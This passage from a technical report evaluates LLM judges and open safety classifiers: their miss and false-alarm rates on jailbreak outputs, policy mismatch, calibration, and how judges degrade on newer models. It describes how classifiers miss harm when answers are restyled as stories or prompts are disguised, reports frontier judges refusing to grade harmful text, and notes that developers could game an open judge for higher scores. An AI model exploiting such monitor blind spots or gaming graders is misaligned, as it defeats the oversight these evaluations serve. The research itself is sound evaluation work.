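| Reordering | In adults over 60, the drug may reduce pain. | No | 8% |
| Wider population | The drug may reduce pain in adults. | Yes | 30% |
| Hedge removed | The drug reduces pain in adults over 60. | Yes | 21% |

A good judge's scores should stay steady when edits are harmless and change when edits are meaningful. Steadiness alone is weak evidence of a good judge, because a judge that gives nearly every text the same score is also very steady. Mistral-Small 3.2 scored Zhang and Yang's research proposals this way.

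To compare the judges fairly, Chen and colleagues collected numerical grades and chose a cut-off for each judge that kept its verdict unchanged on at least 90 percent of the harmless edits. The last column of the table shows how often a judge repeated its grade when given the same text again.

| Judge | Weights | Steady under harmless edits | Responded to meaningful edits | Repeated its grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
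| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Proprietary | 92% | 56% | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | Open | 91% | 45% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Proprietary | 97% | 41% | 100% |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | Open | 96% | 31% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 91% | 25% | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | Open | 98% | 17% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 98% | 9% | 97% |

On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed them on only 32 percent of the meaningful ones. Every judge changed its verdict more often when an edit made a claim broader than when it made a claim more confident. GLM-4.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout changed their verdicts least often on both harmless and meaningful edits. GLM's low rate on meaningful edits may be partly due to its coarse grading, which left very few cut-offs to choose from.

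These results do not show whether open judges are less responsive in general. Both proprietary models are small and cheap, and the open Nemotron did better than one of them. The task is also narrow, since a judge that overlooks a missing "may" could still be good at spotting a wrong date or a bug in a program.

The last column matters most to anyone who chooses an open judge for its repeatability. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least repeatable of the seven judges and the most responsive to meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the most repeatable, always gave the same grade but missed 59 percent of the meaningful changes.

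## How well open safety classifiers detect harm compared with frontier models

OpenAI's open gpt-oss-safeguard detects harm nearly as well as a frontier model when it checks one safety rule at a time, but much less well when it applies a whole policy. The error rates of older open classifiers with fixed categories vary too much between tests to summarize in a single figure.

This is partly because "harmful" has no meaning apart from a written policy, and sensible policies differ. If a user asks a chatbot to translate a hateful leaflet, *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) counts a faithful translation as unsafe because it reproduces the harmful meaning, but a translation company might allow it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counts malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, because the chatbot tried to comply, but a policy concerned only with real damage might allow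 it.

Harmful answers are also rare. Yang and colleagues tested four large open chatbots on 538 risky Chinese prompts, and the chatbots gave unsafe answers 0.93 to 3.35 percent of the time. If 2 percent of 1,000 answers were harmful, a classifier that caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the safe answers would raise 49 false alarms.

A missed harmful answer is usually harder for an evaluator to correct than a false alarm. Someone can read the 69 flagged answers in an afternoon and discard the 49 false alarms, but finding a harmful answer that the classifier passed would mean reading the other 931.

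### Equal accuracy, unequal misses

Accuracy treats both kinds of error alike. *RealGuard* (2026) tested open classifiers on users' requests and found almost the same accuracy for Llama Guard 3 8B (86.5 percent) and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 4B (85.7 percent). But Llama Guard caught 63.4 percent of the harmful requests and Qwen3Guard caught 94.6 percent. Their F1 scores imply that about 24 percent of the requests were harmful, which gives roughly these results per 1,000 requests:

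| Classifier | Harmful requests missed (of 240) | Safe requests wrongly flagged (of 760) | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88 | 47 | 865 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B (strict) | 13 | 130 | 857 |

The counts are approximate because the published figures are averages over several benchmarks. Part of the difference comes from the choice of threshold. Qwen3Guard has a middle label for controversial texts, which its strict setting counts as unsafe.

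On chatbots' answers, Qwen3Guard was more accurate (83.8 against 76.0 percent) and also caught more of the harm (82.4 against 53.6 percent), so threshold choice cannot explain the results. Llama Guard 4 missed 47 percent of the harmful answers, no better than its predecessor.

### How JailbreakBench chose an open judge

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case of researchers choosing an open safety judge over a proprietary one. They needed a judge for a public leaderboard of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot break its rules. They tested six candidates on 300 prompts and responses, including 100 harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak responses and agreed about 95 percent of the time.

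| Judge | Harmful responses missed (of 110) | Safe responses wrongly flagged (of 190) | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B with a custom prompt | 6 | 22 | 90.7% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 19 | 90.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 12 | 25 | 87.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 14 | 51 | 78.3% |
| Llama Guard | 67 | 17 | 72.0% |
| Keyword rules | 10 | 122 | 56.0% |

Chao and colleagues compared Llama-3 70B with GPT-4 and found that the number of correct labels differed by only one. They chose the open model because GPT-4 was "expensive to query and subject to change".

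The HarmBench classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B trained to judge jailbreaks, was a common choice at the time. It missed few harmful responses here but wrongly flagged many of the harmless look-alikes. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, by contrast, it missed most of the successful attacks on Llama-3. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a published miss rate will hold for a different chatbot or set of topics.

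### Newer comparisons

Few tests compare current classifiers with frontier models on human-labelled data and report both false positives and false negatives. The available ones do not consistently favour the proprietary models. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 responses to jailbreaks. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3 agreed with one expert on 97 percent of the responses and with the other on 95 percent, while GPT-4o agreed with them on 92 and 89 percent. The experts agreed with each other on 93 percent.

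*MultiBreak* (2026) compared Llama Guard and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with human labels. GPT-4.1 mini raised far fewer false alarms but agreed less with people overall, so it must have missed more harm. When two newer open classifiers, Qwen3Guard 8B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, judged the same attacks, the resulting success rates differed by about 30 percent for two of the chatbots.

*TRACE* (2026) tested 18 classifiers and found that they balance misses against false alarms very differently. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced, missed 9.6 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1 percent of safe ones. Yang and colleagues ran seven open classifiers, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, on disguised versions of their risky prompts and the chatbots' answers. No classifier had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms, and some disguises made all seven miss more.

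That test cannot show whether frontier models would have done better, because they supplied most of the reference labels. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled every answer, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases on which they disagreed. Experts then checked between 20 and 80 percent of the answers, checking more where the models had disagreed more. If a classifier was right and the panel was wrong, the classifier would be scored as wrong unless an expert corrected the label.

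*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst figures. Four open judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, were on average only slightly better than guessing on 2,746 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful. The sample was unusually hard, though, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and they found just 22 percent of those harmful. It therefore left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right and kept the safe answers that a similar model had wrongly flagged. A judge could be right on 90 percent of ordinary traffic and still do badly on this set.

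Some attacks try a request up to 10,000 times and count as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. Even a judge that wrongly flags only one safe answer in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 safe answers. In one comparison, the attack that seemed strongest ranked weakest once the researchers allowed for the judge's false alarms.

### Scored on somebody else's rules

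A classifier trained on one list of hazards will do badly on a test labeled using another, even if it interprets every text correctly. This problem is called policy mismatch. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset built from written safety policies, has some extreme examples. The table gives results on one of its sets of requests.

| Classifier | Harmful requests missed | Safe requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
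| ShieldGemma 9B | 100% | 0% |
| Azure Content Safety (proprietary) | 100% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 60% | 2% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 39% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 10% | 90% |

The rates move in steps of 1.6 points, so the set probably had only about 60 requests of each kind. ShieldGemma flagged nothing, probably because its policies do not cover the subject rather than because it lacks the ability. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that the same model caught half of the harmful answers in a sample from JailbreakBench. Llama Guard 2 missed fewer harmful requests, but it flagged safe requests just as often and so did not distinguish between the two.

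An evaluator can test whether a model's errors come from a missing policy or from inability by adding the policy to the prompt and running the test again. If the errors fall, the model could do the task but lacked the policy. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) tried this with Llama-3 70B on 2,000 hand-labelled responses. Listing the harmful categories in the prompt produced higher agreement with human labels than JailbreakBench's prompt did, and the model then missed less harm than any other open judge in the comparison.

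Some developers now remove the mismatch in labelling standards before they compare models. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a classifier of that name, gave gpt-oss-safeguard the labelling standard that its own classifier was trained on. Otherwise, the comparison would have favoured the new classifier.

### Classifiers that read the evaluator's policy

Giving a model a written policy works only if the model can apply it, and classifiers with fixed categories often cannot. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) found that safety classifiers such as ShieldGemma did poorly at checking compliance with a supplied policy, while frontier models and large open models did well.

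*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of models built to detect harm. Each of 1,000 conversations comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so that a rule against giving out addresses might not apply to a registered business. The third expresses such rules in invented terms that no model can have seen in training. The model must list every rule the conversation breaks, usually about six, and the table gives the percentage of cases where the list was exactly right.

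| Model | Weights | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole policy at once* | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Proprietary | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 53.8 | 30.1 | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 50.4 | 29.6 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Open | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| *One rule at a time* | | | | |
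| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Open | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

An exact match is hard to achieve, since a model that judged each rule correctly 95 percent of the time would get all 16 right in only 44 percent of cases. But gpt-oss-safeguard's drop from 38.6 to 2.0 is much steeper than the drops for the other models. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the related exceptions, most of its gap to GPT-5.5 disappeared, which shows that it could apply a single rule but could not work out how 30 rules fit together.

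An evaluator can do that sorting in advance and still use the open classifier, but this takes 16 or more calls per conversation. A large general open model is the simpler choice for a long policy, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 stayed within a few points of the proprietary models.

Frontier models wrote the policies, and a panel of them chose the labels by majority vote. Experts agreed with over 90 percent of the labels they sampled. This method may favour GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose predecessors were on the panel, though DeepSeek was not on it and did nearly as well.

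Safety training may give a classifier little advantage over a general model of the same size. In *CourtGuard* (2026), the general model gpt-oss-20b, given a grading prompt, matched or beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on most tests.

### Judges that keep their own policy

A model can also interpret a policy correctly and still apply the one it learned in training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on prompts that professional annotators had labelled by topic and severity. The researchers could use these labels to work out the new correct answers when they changed the policy.

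Removing the policy from the instructions changed average accuracy by no more than two points. One altered policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sex as unsafe, and another banned even neutral information on sensitive topics. On the multilingual prompts, more than 15 percent of the verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed about 5 percent.

The judges understood the instructions, since they changed more than twice as many verdicts when Alloula and colleagues kept the altered definitions but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". Accuracy improved in eight of ten comparisons but fell from 68 to 49 percent in one, so an evaluator who switches to numbers should test the change on labelled examples.

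Frontier models varied widely in how well they followed altered policies. GPT-5.2 did better than most, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among the worst. The researchers also tested an absurd policy that treated only ball sports as unsafe. Most judges applied it almost perfectly to texts about sport, but Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's safety classifier did not.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that four judges, mostly small and cheap, responded about as strongly to a cosmetic rewrite of a policy as to a real change in its meaning. Evaluators whose scores change after they edit a policy should therefore also test a rewording that keeps the same meaning.

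### Judges that refuse to grade

Safety graders have to read harmful text, which general models sometimes refuse to do. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 refused 7.9 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1 percent, while gpt-oss-safeguard-120b refused 0.5 percent. Alloula and colleagues got no usable verdict from Claude 4.5 Sonnet on more than 10 percent of one public dataset because of content filtering. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary judges partly because sending them harmful texts had often led to account suspensions.

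Open weights remove the risk of suspension, but the judge may still refuse to grade a case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 6.1 percent of cases, and JailbreakBench could not use Llama-3 8B as a judge because it refused so often. Zhang and colleagues leave refused cases out of the scores. An evaluator who does the same when grading a chatbot's answers may drop the most harmful ones and report too low a rate of harm.

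### Does a score of 0.9 mean 90 percent?

An evaluator might want to send every text that ShieldGemma scores between 0.3 and 0.7 to a human reader. This makes sense only if the scores match how often the texts are really harmful. The usual measure of this calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts verdicts into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

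ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in group m, and N is the total. Suppose a classifier gives 100 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 75 right, then gives 50 verdicts with an average confidence of 0.65 and gets 30 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so the error is (100/150) × 0.20 + (50/150) × 0.05 = 0.15.

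In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration error of nine open classifiers on 12 datasets, meaning the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. The lowest average error was 14.4 percent for user prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4 percent for chatbot answers (MD-Judge). They consider anything above 10 percent poor. Llama Guard 3 averaged 24 percent on answers. The errors were mostly overconfidence, and several classifiers gave most of their verdicts at 90 to 100 percent confidence. Having people review only the uncertain cases would therefore miss many of the mistakes.

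Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the answers. Llama Guard 2's calibration error was 5.8 percent on answers from Qwen and 39.4 percent on answers from Zephyr, another open chatbot. A fixed confidence threshold can therefore treat two chatbots differently.

Liu and colleagues found a possible cause when they replaced the chatbot's answer with a blank space, which cannot be harmful. Llama Guard 3 assigned "safe" an average probability of 63 percent when the user's question was safe and 16 percent when it was unsafe. The classifier was partly grading the question, which would penalise a chatbot for receiving an unsafe one.

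Simple corrections helped only a little. Dividing the logits by a constant chosen on a separate dataset reduced Llama Guard 3's error on answers from 24 to 22 percent, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4 to 14.5 percent. The constant would probably work better if the evaluator chose it using labelled answers from the chatbot being evaluated. The method requires the model's probabilities, which many proprietary graders do not return.

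A well-calibrated score overstates the probability of harm when harm becomes rarer. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of harm on a test set in which half the texts are harmful. That score multiplies the odds of harm by 9. If only 5 percent of a chatbot's answers are harmful, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32 percent.

### Changes of style and language

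A classifier should judge a harmful answer the same way whether it is written as a list or as a story. Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite 100 answers from JailbreakBench's judge test, half of them harmful, in three styles. A person who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels gave the same label at least 99 percent of the time. The table gives the share of harmful answers each classifier missed.

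| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |

With 50 harmful answers, each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points, so small differences are not meaningful. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12 to 36 percent when the answers were written as stories, a difference of 12 answers. It would therefore make a chatbot that tends to write narratives look safer than an equally harmful one that doesn't. Llama Guard 3 instead raised more false alarms on stories, up from 12 to 18 percent. The developers may have trained both classifiers on similar data, so the error rates for the original style could be too low.

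A judge's accuracy ranking can change widely between languages. In Alloula and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the most accurate judge in Korean but seventh in Japanese. Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model from Cohere, came first on a Korean knowledge test but last at judging safety in Korean, so general knowledge of a language did not guarantee accurate safety judgments in it.

Errors caused by unfamiliar slang are easier to fix. On English prompts containing expressions from after July 2024, adding a short explanation of the new term raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06. With these explanations, the older open-weight Llama 3.1 70B became competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

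## Fixed judges grading newer and stronger models

An old judge can handle new slang if someone explains it, but there is no equally simple fix when the chatbots it grades become more capable. Suppose an evaluator stored a judge in 2024 and has used it to grade every new chatbot since. The judge would still give the same text the same score, apart from small rounding effects. But a 2024 chatbot and a 2026 chatbot make different mistakes, and if the judge catches most of the first one's errors but few of the second one's, their scores are not comparable.

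### Judges trained on older models' answers

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from weaker models and tested them on answers from stronger ones. They used olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers, and nine open models attempted each problem 20 times. The four weaker models, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, stood in for older chatbots, and the five stronger models, which solved 42 to 50 percent, stood in for newer ones. Most, but not all, of the stronger models were released later than the weaker ones.

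Each training pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer by the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising a model's style. GPT-4o judged the pairs and explained its verdicts, some of which were right and others wrong. The researchers then trained three base models in three ways: by imitating the right verdicts, by preference training (the method Together AI used), or by both. They trained each judge once on the weaker models' answers and once on the stronger models'.

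The table gives accuracy on problems that were not in the training data. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct answer in both orders.

| Base model | Training | Weaker models' answers | Stronger models' answers | Stronger models' answers, after retraining on such answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% | |
| | Imitation | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% |
| | Preference | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
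| | Both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% | |
| | Imitation | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| | Preference | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| | Both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% | |
| | Imitation | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| | Preference | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| | Both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

All nine trained judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Retraining on such answers recovered 0.3 to 7.6 points. Each test set had about 2,500 pairs, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

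The untrained models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points, and their average loss (3.5 points) was almost the same as the trained judges' (3.6). Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the stronger models' answers being harder to judge, not from outdated training. The gains from retraining are better evidence that training goes out of date, because the test pairs stayed the same and only the training answers changed.

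The retrained judges also graded the weaker models' answers fairly well. Their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on those answers. An evaluator could therefore grade archived answers with a retrained judge without losing much accuracy, although individual verdicts would change.

Updating an old judge worked less well than training a new one. Singh and colleagues gave the three preference-trained judges one more round of training on the stronger models' answers. One judge gained 3.3 points on such answers, another gained 0.7 and the third gained nothing, which left them about 4 points behind the judges trained afresh. Singh and colleagues say that the benefit of training afresh largely disappears, but the near-zero figures they cite measure the gain from updating. A longer update might have helped more, since the original training had three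 rounds.

The judges were also better at grading questions they had seen in training, even when the answers were new. Accuracy was lower on unfamiliar questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. The untrained models did about equally well on both sets, so the unfamiliar questions were not simply harder. A judge may therefore become less accurate when an evaluator replaces an old benchmark with a new one.

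The losses were only 0.1 to 1.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. How quickly a judge goes out of date therefore seems to depend on the subject.

### Better answers hide their mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows why stronger models' answers are harder to judge. Fifteen models graded one another's answers without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong math answers but only 17 percent of Qwen3 32B's. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake.

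Suppose one chatbot answers 50 percent of questions correctly and its successor answers 70 percent correctly. If the judge accepts every correct answer but rejects only about 68 percent of the first chatbot's wrong answers and 17 percent of the second's, it will score them at 66 and 95 percent. The improvement then looks like 29 points instead of 20, and the next chatbot can score at most 5 points higher.

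Part of the contrast may come from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 being in the same family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that good problem-solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. But Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with nearly all their judges, so shared family cannot fully explain the contrast. An evaluator can at least avoid that part by choosing a judge from a different family.

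A judge can also underrate a new model. Hamada, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, had judges compare transcripts in which models solved tasks correctly, then used the comparisons to predict the models' performance on harder tasks. The predictions were close for three ordinary models but far too low for the mathematical ability of five early reasoning models. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts roughly halved the error, but this could be due to chance because the study included so few models.

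Yet the judges' predictions did not get worse as the models' ability rose further above that of the strongest model used for calibration. This does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, because predicting ability is a different task from marking answers. It suggests that a new kind of model can mislead a judge more than a stronger model of a familiar kind.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Tan and colleagues found that general models judge about as accurately as they solve problems. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined this link question by question. Financial professionals wrote 160 business questions with full answers, such as how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and people marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect.

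Five of the models then acted as judges and had to choose the correct answer from each pair. The table gives their agreement with the human markers (kappa), split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself and whether it saw a human-written reference answer.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered correctly, with reference | Answered wrongly, with reference |
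|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged well on questions it could answer but poorly on the rest, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on questions it had got wrong. Providing reference answers closed most of the gap, and with them the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B did at least as well as GPT-4o.

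Zhou and colleagues' results help explain this. Their judges tended to solve a problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they were grading. When they wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake 39 percent of the time.

A reference answer must be correct to help the judge. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its kappa rose to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly but fell to 0.16 on the others. In a separate comparison, the judges' average kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. It was 0.61 with references that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed as correct, close to the 0.69 with human-written ones. An evaluator can therefore save time by having a model draft the references, but someone must check them. Of the 40 references GPT-4 originally wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15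 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a similar link in a different setting. A model was 15.5 percentage points less accurate as a judge on requests where it had failed to improve its own answer without a user's feedback. It was judging a smaller model's answers, so a preference for its own mistakes does not alone explain the drop.

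### Is judging easier than solving?

People who expect weaker judges to keep up with stronger models often argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* and gives sudoku as an example. Solving a puzzle takes a long time, but anyone who knows the rules can quickly check the solution.

*Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that language models can check an answer more easily than they can produce one. It supports this with the widely held belief that P ≠ NP, which means that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. The comparison works only for tasks with a quick check. A judge can check a finished sudoku grid from the grid alone, but to check a figure for the cost of a lease, it has to redo the calculation.

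A small stored judge can now grade answers to hard mathematics problems if it has a reference answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an answer meant the same as the reference. They measured agreement with the correct marks by Scott's π, which is similar to kappa. An open Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference but only 0.72 without it. Chandak and colleagues say that only API models used to be good enough for this job.

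This method needs questions with a single correct answer. When the researchers adapted two multiple-choice benchmarks, they had to drop more than half the questions, mostly because they were too vague without the answer options. Matching also does not suit summaries, translations or proofs. A rubric can divide such work into smaller checks, as *ExpertLongBench* does, but the judge may still miss a mistake that the rubric's author did not foresee.

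A long answer can be hard to judge even when every step is visible. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) had GPT-5 grade 48 olympiad proofs written by gpt-oss, a weaker open model. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Using a judge that is stronger than the model it grades is therefore not enough to make the judge reliable.

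Longer inputs may widen the gap between judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 decision models, which are fast and write no text. When given a reference answer, the best came close to a reasoning judge on correctness at about one-sixteenth of the cost. On long inputs, however, they trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points.

There is less evidence about long professional work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a model's grades for written answers in a Polish legal exam differed substantially from people's grades. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, concludes that human experts are still the best judges of such work, but it tested only one AI judge. Neither result shows how much worse an older open judge would have done.

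In safety grading, a small classifier can recognise a plain refusal, but deciding whether instructions for making a toxin would work may take as much knowledge of chemistry as writing them. As chatbots get better at chemistry, an old judge could miss dangerous answers that it cannot assess.

### When the judge's errors cancel

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model has changed may not need a judge that is more capable than the model. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a judge's blind spots cancel out if they are the same before and after the change, unless the change falls entirely within a blind spot.

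For a yes-or-no label, constant errors preserve the direction of a change but make it look smaller:

measured change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

The grader in the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot answers had a sensitivity of 40 percent and a specificity of about 96 percent, so the harmful rate it measured would change by only about 36 percent as much as the true rate. If the true rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, the measured rate would rise from 6.0 to 7.8 percent.

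This works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the new chatbot's harmful answers were harder to recognise and the judge's sensitivity fell to 20 percent, the measured rate would be 5.8 percent, and the chatbot would look slightly safer even though it gave twice as many harmful answers.

Kaplan tested the method on small open models before and after further training on medical or financial advice. These two versions probably differ less in their mistakes than two generations of a chatbot do, so the cancellation is less certain when an evaluator compares new releases.

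Rescoring old anchor texts will not reveal this problem, because a frozen judge gives them the same scores as before. The evaluator also needs people to label some answers from each new chatbot.

### Does a frontier judge escape the problem?

An open judge that is some months behind the chatbot it grades is weakest on the questions that matter most for measuring progress. These are the problems that new chatbots can solve but older models, including the frozen judge, could not. This may hardly matter if the evaluator has reliable reference answers. Without them, the judge may accept a convincing mistake or reject a correct solution that it cannot follow.

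A frontier judge can answer more of the hard questions, which postpones the problem. But a company testing its newest and strongest model may have no stronger judge available, and the best one may be the model itself or a closely related model. Lu and colleagues found that these judges are the most likely to accept the model's mistakes.

A better judge may also add little on the hardest problems. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller open-weight Qwen2.5 7B to filter out wrong mathematics answers. GPT-4o did only slightly better than Qwen on the hardest problems and on answers from the strongest models. Both judges are now old, and newer judges could solve many of those problems, but current chatbots also make subtler mistakes.

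To keep the judge as strong as the newest models, the evaluator has to keep replacing it, and each replacement can shift the scores, as happened with Sunkavalli's essay grades. Reference answers make a frozen judge more useful, but they are expensive. The financial professionals in Krumdick and colleagues' study needed about an hour to write and check each question and answer. Once new chatbots answer nearly all of the stored questions correctly, the evaluator has to pay for harder ones, which fewer people can write.

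## What holding the weights permits and what publishing them exposes

Better reference answers can improve an old judge's grading. Someone who holds the weights can also inspect more of the judge's computation than its verdict, and can train it further. But a chatbot's developer can often download the same weights and use the judge to train a chatbot that gets higher scores without giving better answers.

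### Scores between the whole numbers

Suppose a rubric judge prints a 4 for two answers. For answer A, it gave the score 4 a probability of 60 percent and the score 5 a probability of 40 percent. For answer B, it gave 4 the same 60 percent but put the other 40 percent on a score of 2. The printed scores are equal, but the expected scores are not:

expected score = Σ s × P(s)

Here s is each possible score and P(s) is its probability, and the result is 4.4 for A and 3.2 for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason judges' scores contradict their comparisons.

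Using a judge's whole distribution over scores usually improves its grading. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the distribution's mean consistently beat the most likely score, whether the judge scored answers alone, in pairs or in lists. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found the same in most cases, and they also trained a small program to combine several judges' distributions. The combined scores' rank correlation with the reference scores was on average 0.04 higher than the best single judge's, and it was higher in 12 of 16 test settings.

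*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that a judge's mean score and its most likely score were often similar when the judge reasoned before scoring. An evaluator who uses a reasoning judge therefore loses less by not having the probabilities.

### What the APIs still return

Proprietary APIs used to offer some of this information, but several have withdrawn it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists token probabilities as unsupported in the November 2026 models. Google added them to Vertex AI in July 2025, and Dong (2025) wrote in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box". A user later reported on Google's forum, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that they had stopped working overnight for two preview models. When J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6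 Flash)* whether this was a bug, someone who appeared to be Google staff replied that it was intended for all 3.x models.

Anthropic lets customers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's API. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this service ignores requests for token probabilities without returning an error. A grading script that requests them would run normally, and the evaluator might notice the missing probabilities only when trying to use them.

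API users can still estimate an expected score by running the judge many times and averaging the results. For answer B, 25 runs would give an average with a standard error of about 0.2 points. That is often precise enough, but it takes 25 calls, while someone who holds the weights can get the exact expected score from one run.
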